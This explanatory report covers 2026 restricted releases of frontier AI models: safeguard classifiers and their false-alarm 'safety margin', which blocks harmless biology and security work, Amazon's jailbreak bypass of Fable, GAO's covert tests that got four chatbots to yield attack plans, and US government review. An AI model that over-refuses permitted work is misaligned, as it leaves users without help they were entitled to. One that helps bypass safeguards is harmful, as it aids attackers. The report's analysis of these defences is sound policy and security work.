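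Refusals were already a common complaint in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November, some researchers were saying that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers with modified open models. OpenAI's own figures support that claim, since Blue access did little for advanced requests. Individuals can't apply for Red, however skilled they are.

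Volunteers who maintain small open-source projects have to handle work that other people generate with AI models. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a program that a huge number of other programs use to move data, said in April that he was spending hours a day on AI-assisted security reports, many of them really good. Access to a strong model might help someone like him sort the reports and write patches, but he would still have only the same number of hours to work with.

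The developers reply that they are widening access as fast as they safely can and helping those who don't have it. OpenAI says its identity checks are an objective standard that avoids arbitrary choices. In its Patch the Planet project, security engineers check findings and work on patches with maintainers (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government bodies and essential services with little money. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers apply for access and has a fund for fixing their software. A company without approval can hire an OpenAI partner that is allowed to use Daybreak models in its security services.

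Much of this help is real, and a finished patch may help a volunteer with no time more than access to the model would. But an identity check makes access objective only if passing it is enough to get in. OpenAI also judges how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity, and outsiders can't check that judgement. Sending everyone else to approved partners gives those partners more business, which is what the kingmaker complaint is about. The scale was also small for a long time. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Its 200 partners were at most about one in a thousand of them.

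Foreign defenders have an extra reason to worry, because their access depends on decisions in Washington. After the export controls in June, Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 to US organisations that the government had approved. Glasswing's expansion did reach more than 15 countries, and Anthropic intends to add others. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, but it would still need developers to supply the models and governments to allow their export.

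## One model released in two versions

In a two-version release, the developer sells everyone a model with some capabilities blocked, and gives vetted users the same underlying model with fewer blocks. This lets the developer earn money from ordinary uses immediately while still choosing who gets the dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 is the clearest example. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* described the two as identical except for the limits on Fable. Fable passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on its outputs) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that anyone who already had Mythos Preview could move to Mythos 5 the same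 day.

OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in two versions in September. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while the version for approved customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme helps with common defensive work. At launch, even the Daybreak version wouldn't develop exploits, Forlini reported. Google's Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders a version of Gemini 4 Argon with specialised security capabilities, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*. Google later offered a security version of its stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in the same way (India TV News' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon rolls out to developers and AI Ultra subscribers*).

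### Whether the public has the same model

Anthropic states that the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are one underlying model, and that their test scores differ only where Fable's safeguards intervene. Fable users therefore have the same model as Mythos users in the sense that both versions use the same weights, though neither group has a copy of the weights.

OpenAI's most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, is by contrast a version of Astra trained for security work. Its weights differ from those of the public model, so removing the blocks from public Astra would not turn it into GPT-6 Cyber. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Cyber beat Astra on most security tasks, including ones that Astra attempted without refusing.

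For ordinary work, Fable and Mythos are nearly interchangeable. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions used only Fable's own answers, and a weaker model answered at least once in the rest, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

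How often users run into a block depends on their work. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks, so a biologist may spend much of the day working with a weaker model, while a person who writes sales reports may never see a block.

For dangerous work, the public in effect has an older model. Fable's classifiers block requests for penetration testing (staging an attack on a system to find its weak points) and for writing exploits, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5, so the gap between it and Mythos is probably wider. Anthropic also quotes an unnamed security firm that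 found that every other frontier model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

A few skills are limited in both versions. During training, Anthropic held back gains in some kinds of research that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It says Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are roughly level with Opus 5.5 in these areas. A user who gets past a classifier can reach only the skills the model has learned, so the limits set in training still hold. The drawback is that Anthropic can't give the missing skills to vetted users either.

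### How a request gets blocked

Fable handles a request in these steps:

1. A user sends the request.
2. A classifier judges whether it asks for something potentially harmful. Classifiers also check what Fable writes.
3. If the classifier finds nothing wrong, Fable answers.
4. If it flags the request, it stops Fable from answering, and the user gets a notice.
5. A weaker model answers instead. For Fable 5.2, this is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

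In most Claude apps, the switch to the weaker model is automatic. Anthropic says companies that call Fable through the API have to set it up themselves.

When a classifier flags a harmless request, the user still gets an answer from the weaker model, though it may be worse. An attacker gets an answer too, so this approach is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous task. Anthropic chose Opus 4.8 for high-risk requests because it judged that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete them.

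Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it reviews past use for patterns that a single request wouldn't reveal. It expects each of these defences to fail sometimes, and relies on an attacker having to get past several.

A request to find the flaws in a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the engineer who maintains it or from a thief, so Fable's classifiers are meant to block such requests for everyone. Anthropic also offers Mythos to vetted users, because vetting provides information about who is asking.

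### The safety margin

A classifier can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose people send 10,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and the classifier gives every request a danger score. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks only requests with high scores, while a wide margin means it also blocks those with middling scores.

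| Invented example: 10,000 requests, 50 of them harmful | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 40 | 48 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 60 | 450 |
| False alarms as a share of all blocks | 60% | 90% |

The wide margin catches eight more harmful requests and causes 390 more false alarms, or about 49 for each extra harmful request caught. This is worthwhile if a missed request could lead to an attack on a bank, but not if the harmful requests would have produced only what a search engine could. Most people who get a false alarm just receive a somewhat worse answer. Under the wide margin, nine out of ten people who see a block have done nothing wrong, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones.

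Even the wide margin wouldn't stop a persistent attacker by itself, because it misses 4% of harmful requests in the example. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also has to notice the failed attempts and close the account, which is one reason Anthropic wants to keep records of Fable's traffic.

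A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If the classifier in the example blocked 55% fewer requests and still caught 48 harmful ones, its false alarms would fall from 450 to about 176.

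Anthropic can easily count the fall in blocks, but the claim about robustness is much harder to check. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the underlying model before release, but testing what the model can do does not confirm that its classifiers let through no more attacks than before.

### The bypass that Amazon's researchers found

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on both versions because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

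Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, at least eight including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

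If that's right, the margin worked as intended, but the block had protected very little in this case. Fable would have passed a blocked request to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws unless its own safeguards stopped it.

But Anthropic was defending a product that the government had just forced off the market, and its comparison covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The comparison is good evidence that the researchers gained little from the bypass, but weaker evidence about what someone more ambitious might have gained from it. Anthropic said that it had found no sign of abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had examined the old and new safeguards and thought both extremely strong. CAISI's support matters more than Anthropic's own view, although Anthropic reported it.

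Anthropic fixed the problem with a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

The 99% applies to one technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained the classifier to recognise. It doesn't measure how well Fable would resist a new one. Anthropic thinks nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Before the launch, it had doubled the staff working on Fable's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers still found a way past them.

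### Judging how serious a bypass is

The June episode showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic divides jailbreaks into three groups. Minor ones get the model to answer only requests that are probably harmless, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous task, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks. As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

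It also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, and began drafting a shared standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or other common tools can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skill and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
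| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass scores low for capability gain. A bypass could score high on ease and discoverability and still deserve little attention if it produced only material found in a public textbook. A bypass that only a few specialists could find would be more worrying, and might justify an emergency response, if it let anyone who obtained it use Fable as if it were Mythos.

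The same bypass can also score differently over time. Once GLM-5.3 became a free download in August, a Fable bypass that unlocked only GLM-5.3's level of skill would have scored lower for capability gain than in July, because an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. The lower score is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for blocking tasks that GLM-5.3 can do.

The scores may also depend on who assigns them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell Claude through their cloud services, so they lose sales when a government suspends it and may prefer a scale that rates most bypasses as minor. They also compete with Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers found the June bypass. A government could address most of this objection by scoring bypasses itself, using the same four criteria.

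### The covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress and has no product to sell, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Its investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a bomb and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. The results came out on 18 November (MeriTalk, 2026).

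All four systems resisted, for instance by refusing requests or removing information, but the investigators got past the safeguards on each and had usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. They assembled attack plans from the answers and checked them with experts, and GAO judged the plans largely viable. GAO's Kevin Walsh said the results were evidence that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

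Four successes in four attempts show that people could bypass the safeguards, but not how often they would succeed. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the trials were too few for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the companies.

It's also unclear how much the chatbots added, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience for the plans. GAO did not compare the chatbots with an ordinary web search, which it considered outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Some answers were also wrong. One plan used a date when no event was taking place, and other answers included inaccurate maps.

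Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the tested models as Claude 4, the GPT-5 series, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, all released before Fable 5 and Astra. OpenAI later gave Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and reported that Astra generally refused more of them and offered safer alternatives. Nobody independent has verified this. Old requests are also an easier test than an investigator who changes her approach after each refusal.

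GAO's findings are therefore weak evidence about the classifiers in a two-version release. Anthropic built Fable's wide margin after the tests and aimed it at fields such as cybersecurity and biology, which don't cover a physical attack on the grid. The findings are more useful as evidence about persistence. Each of the four systems refused at first but complied within hours, and one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. If a developer reacts that slowly, a classifier that stops most single requests won't stop a person who keeps trying.

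### How long the public waits

The developers usually gave a new model to a small group first, even when they planned to sell it to everyone. The table shows the number of days from first use by outside customers or partners to general availability. First use excludes safety testing done for the developer.

| Model | First outside users | Wider release | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Project Glasswing partners, 7 April | Paying customers, 9 June | 63 |
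| GPT-5.6 Sol | A limited group | Paying customers | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak organisations, 3 September | Paying customers, in stages from 4 September | A few |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security partners, 30 September | Paid API, Pro and Ultra plans, 13 October | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Security researchers, 28 October | Paid API and Ultra plan, 10 November | 13 |
| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Vetted and paying customers together, November | The same release | 0 |

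Astra's figure is vague because OpenAI released the model gradually. It reached the first Pro and Business customers after one day (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan began getting it within days, but only in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available*). Developers could use it through the API, but OpenAI didn't say when every eligible subscriber would get it (Engadget, *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to paying users for the delay and offered to reset their usage limits (Free Press Journal, *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*).

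Google opened Argon to selected cybersecurity partners on 30 September (Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*) and to paying customers worldwide 13 days later (Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Carbon's wider release also took 13 days (Mynavi News' *Google最上位AI「Gemini 4 Carbon」を一般提供。複数エージェントによる開発作業にも対応*, 2026). Consumers needed the $100-a-month Ultra plan to use Carbon (Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). Free users got neither Astra nor Argon when the wider releases began.

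The table is weak evidence that the wait is getting shorter, even though every release after Fable 5 took about two weeks or less. The 63-day figure spans two different models, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an update of Mythos Preview. If we count from Mythos 5 instead, the public got the same underlying model on the same day. The drop from 63 days to 13 also compares Anthropic with its competitors, and Google's two figures probably reflect a single policy applied twice in six weeks.

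The wait was long because Anthropic still lacked classifiers that it trusted in April. Once it had built them, it could adapt them for each later model. A new model with familiar dangers will therefore probably reach paying customers within a few weeks of reaching its first outside users. If a model had a dangerous skill that no existing classifier covered, the developer might have to build a new one from scratch, and we can't estimate from the table how long that would take.

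The table also leaves out models that never went on general sale, such as GPT-6 Cyber, and the time each model spent inside the company before outsiders used it. People without Anthropic's approval still can't use the blocked skills, so for them the delay that began on 7 April hasn't ended.

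## Government approval before and after release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 26 June 2026, but the US government asked it to start with a small group of customers. Everyone else waited 13 days. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days.

A government can intervene in a release in four ways:

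- It can test the model early, which adds no wait if the developer has left time for it.
- It can ask the developer to delay the release.
- It can choose the first customers, or help to choose them.
- It can make the developer withdraw a model that people already use.

Delaying a release makes people wait some weeks for a model they have never had. Withdrawing a model is worse for a company that has built its customer service on it, because the service stops working. The legal basis also differs, because a developer can in principle refuse a request to test, wait or favour certain customers, but a government needs a law that allows it to force a withdrawal.

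Early testing is the oldest of these practices in the United States. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tillipman. Neither the agreements nor the assessments gave the government a say in who could use a model.

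### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 went further. Its text in the Federal Register sets out a sequence for models with strong hacking abilities:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can attack computer systems, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it becomes a "covered frontier model".
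3. A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

The order puts the 30 days before release to the trusted partners and sets no date for release to everyone else, though press reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. The waits in the earlier table of 2026 releases start when the first outside customers or partners got each model, so a full government review could add to them. A model that spent 30 days with the government and then 13 with partners would reach paying customers after 43 days. The real delay might be shorter, since the government can test while the developer is still doing its own checks.

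Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Industry had fought for this limit. Trump cancelled the first signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from technology leaders. Twelve days later he signed a version that cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Tillipman reports that some objectors feared a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

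But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. Tillipman also points out that the NSA director can designate a model without a request from the developer. A developer that disagrees has no remedy under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

### The June 2026 episode

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside and outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce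 Department sent the letter.

The letter did not cover Americans, but they lost access too, because it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could obey only by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed on sale.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. For a few days Mythos 5 was available to them while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained offline. One difference was that the government knew who the Mythos users were, whereas anyone with a credit card could sign up for Fable.

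OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and limited it to roughly 20 customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, said the administration had approved them. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. Either way, the limit wasn't OpenAI's idea alone. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross its risk threshold, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news", though the company also cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release.

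The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. On 8 July, Axios reported that OpenAI had approval for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Whether the withdrawal was justified

The government acted because Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that officials feared users would soon gain access to the hacking abilities Anthropic had warned about. The investor David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science advisers, blamed Anthropic for the alarm. He said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect claimed to have built a cyber weapon. A company that describes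 a model this way should expect officials to react strongly to a report that someone has bypassed its safeguards.

Alex Stamos of Stanford University, a former security chief at Facebook, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. CyberScoop noted that existing models could do what Amazon's report described, as Anthropic had also found. Anthropic added that every developer's safeguards have narrow gaps, so a government that withdrew models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

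Anthropic's argument depends on how much officials knew on 12 June. They had a report of a bypass and couldn't yet tell how extensive it was. Anthropic could switch a hosted model back on after a pause, but nobody could undo an attack on a hospital, so a stop of a few days to examine the evidence would have been easy to defend. But the public lost access for 19 days, and Anthropic said on the first day that it had received only verbal evidence.

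The order's ban on foreign nationals is harder to defend, because an American criminal could have used the bypass just as easily. It stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. The department probably targeted foreign nationals because it was using export rules, which treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States.

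According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, these rules fit the case poorly. A model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to such outputs doesn't count as releasing them. The department could in principle have added the model to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic complied without going to court, so no judge had to decide whether the order was lawful.

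Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the affair "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He pointed out that the bureau that had stopped Fable was allowing the sale of advanced AI chips to China. He had thought the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed but at least predictable for companies.

Besides the new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique, Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended:

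- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams and provide computing capacity for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared voluntary standard.

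Several of these extend work Anthropic had already done. For example, the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but it still learned of the bypass from Amazon's report. Expanded access may give officials a better chance of finding such a weakness themselves. Anthropic also asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

### Whether a voluntary review works as a licence

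Many commentators concluded from June that companies need the government's permission to release a frontier model, despite section 3(c). Their argument has this form:

1. Frontier developers depend on the US government, which buys their products and also makes the rules for them.
2. The government has shown that it can take a model off the market.
3. A developer that refuses a request therefore risks far more than it would lose by agreeing.
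4. Developers will agree, and the government will in practice decide when a model comes out and who gets it first.

People on both the left and the right accept this conclusion. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the result "de facto licensing". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, used almost the same words on the day of Sol's limited launch.

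The first premise is partly true. Tillipman describes the government as buyer, rule writer and gatekeeper at once, which no ordinary customer is. But Anthropic had already turned down the defence department over a contract worth little more than 1% of its revenue. Purchasing alone therefore gives the government limited power over a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, so the argument relies mainly on the government's power to make and enforce rules.

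The events of June support the second premise, although a court might have stopped the order if Anthropic had sued. But a developer could win a lawsuit after several months and find that its rivals had released something better in the meantime.

The third premise is about cost, and the two companies' experiences allow a rough comparison. OpenAI cooperated and waited 13 days. Anthropic defied the government and lost Fable for 19 days, only six days longer. Anthropic was taking in about $0.9 billion a week that spring, but customers could still buy its other models, so the order cost it much less than that. However, nobody at Anthropic could know on 12 June that the ban would be so short. The company had also filed for a stock-market listing 11 days earlier, and Bove observed that investors would worry about a government able to turn its models off at will. The listing went ahead in November,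 but only after Anthropic had resolved its dispute with the government.

Bove also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. If the requests came before the order, this is the strongest evidence for the licence argument, because the company refused and the government then compelled it. Other developers would learn to expect an order if they refused a request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, makes the same point about the review in general, saying that once the White House sees a national security risk in a model, its developer cannot realistically refuse.

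Defenders of the order first point to its text. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* argues that section 3(c) ruled out vetting AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vets medicines, an idea Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett had floated. The essay praises the classified test because whether a model can exploit a flaw is a fairly objective question, unlike whether it could help build a biological weapon. But it argues that the review is too weak, since a voluntary scheme can't bind a reckless developer or one that changes its mind. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official also denied that the administration approves releases.

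The denial is hard to reconcile with what the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote on 30 June, that his staff had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The order does not authorise a licence, but the argument never depended on that. The Commerce Department used a separate law to withdraw Fable, and section 5(a) of the order does not affect such laws.

The complaint about weakness is a better reply, because the argument doesn't cover some developers. A foreign company that publishes its weights doesn't need American customers' money or the US government's goodwill in the same way, and the government can't withdraw a file that people have already copied. So the argument applies only to a handful of American companies that sell access to models running on their own or rented computers. Since those companies build most of the models discussed here, this limitation matters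 less to the public than it may seem.

The arrangement also lacks many of the safeguards of ordinary licensing. Someone refused a licence normally learns what standard applied and why she failed it, and can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called June's action the worst version of licensing, because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold or formal test. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that an administration could let one political party's national committee use a new model before an election and keep it from the other. Nobody has reported such a case, but secrecy would make one hard for outsiders to detect.

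### Whether "trusted partners" could keep a model indefinitely

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes the stronger claim that gaps in the order could keep some models from ever reaching the public. The order doesn't define a trusted partner, limit how long early access can last, or state when anyone else may use the model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to keep a model among themselves and a few favoured companies. The essay suggests that leading developers would welcome this because it would protect them from smaller competitors.

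The order doesn't rule this out. But participation is voluntary, so the government can't do it under the order alone. The developer would also have to want it or feel unable to refuse. Developers have strong reasons not to want it. Anthropic's spending commitments, for instance, are far too large for a hundred partners to cover. A developer that kept its best model from the public would also lose customers to any rival that sold something nearly as good.

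The releases after June fit this reasoning. Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as more dangerous, both became available to ordinary paying customers within two weeks of reaching their first users. There is no public record of a frontier model being limited to government-approved partners for months at the government's insistence.

Versions with fewer safeguards are restricted to approved users. In September, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, while anyone could buy Fable 5.1. But Anthropic itself decided to introduce that restriction, and the government has had more influence over which organisations get access than over whether access is restricted.

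The claim would be most plausible for a model with a dangerous skill that no classifier could yet block. The developer couldn't safely sell even a restricted version, and the government might not want it to. Part of the NSA's work is breaking into foreign computers, so its officials might also value a model that finds flaws nobody else can find, and they would have a reason to keep it scarce. Even then, the arrangement would last only until another developer caught up, perhaps one outside the United States.

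### The August framework

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that an official had confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the companies expected to follow the framework had not seen it the day before they met officials at the White House.

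More than ten companies attended a closed-door meeting at the White House on 4 August. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, says that the White House would share the details of the oversight framework only with those present. Two people at the meeting said the administration would not, for now, include open-weight models in the tests. Some participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. The report also says that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary shared the lead.

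The administration has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to score just below the threshold, but this doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. A start-up can't decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it can't read, and a bank can't plan around a review without knowing how long one normally takes. Five Democratic senators asked the White House in a letter before the meeting what standards it used and on what basis it had restricted Anthropic's models.

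The White House framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

### The request about the British institute

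In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relayed a Politico report. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested Astra before its release. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

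The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute then tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November.

For a few weeks, the US government used its influence to keep a model from an ally's safety-testing institute, which had no commercial plans for it. This matters to users everywhere because the institute is one of the few bodies outside the developers that check safeguards before a launch. The episode also makes it more plausible that US officials might one day reserve a strong model for American customers, as the Commerce Department tried to do in June.

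### The accord and the bills in Congress

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built on independent audits and strong internal controls, and as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and set dates for some of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

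| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will bring in controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

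None of these steps concerns who may use a model or when it goes on sale. They could still delay releases indirectly, because a company would find it awkward to launch a model over its own auditor's objection. But the company hires the auditor, and nobody can fine the company for missing a deadline.

The government has begun to use firmer language. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, whereas an earlier order called every duty it placed on AI companies "voluntary". The task force's statement concerns what happens inside the companies more than public access to their models.

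Several bills in Congress would replace this patchwork with law, including the FRONTIER Act, which has support from both parties in the House of Representatives, and the AI Kill Switch Act. Together, they would require tests before release, independent audits and incident reports, and would create ways to suspend a dangerous system. None had become law by late November, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of a law firm's article.

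The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. On the day it lost Fable, Anthropic said it supported a similar power, provided that the process is transparent and based on technical facts. It accepted that a government should sometimes be able to block a release, but objected to how the government had acted. Such a law would limit the government as well as developers. Under a procedure like the Center's, the Commerce Department would have had to publish its reasons in June and defend them to a judge.

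The developers disagree about the rest. According to Yicai's report, OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace state laws, while Anthropic opposes cancelling state laws unless Congress passes something equally strong. Google prefers an independent body, backed by industry and supervised by the government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia warn against early limits on open models. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reported that the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules on 30 November. Both companies also have a commercial reason to want them, since a law that bound every developer would end the competitive disadvantage of being more cautious than the others.

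### Europe, China and the US states

Other authorities have different powers over release, and these make some routes to the public easier than others.

| Rules | Power over a release | Routes they favour |
|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Early tests, requests to wait and a say in the first customers; export controls can force a withdrawal | Vetted users first, then a version with blocks for everyone |
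| EU AI Act | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Hosted services, which a developer can change or switch off |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Security assessment for many services open to the public | Internal and business use |
| California and New York | Safety plans and incident reports, but no approval of each model | None in particular |

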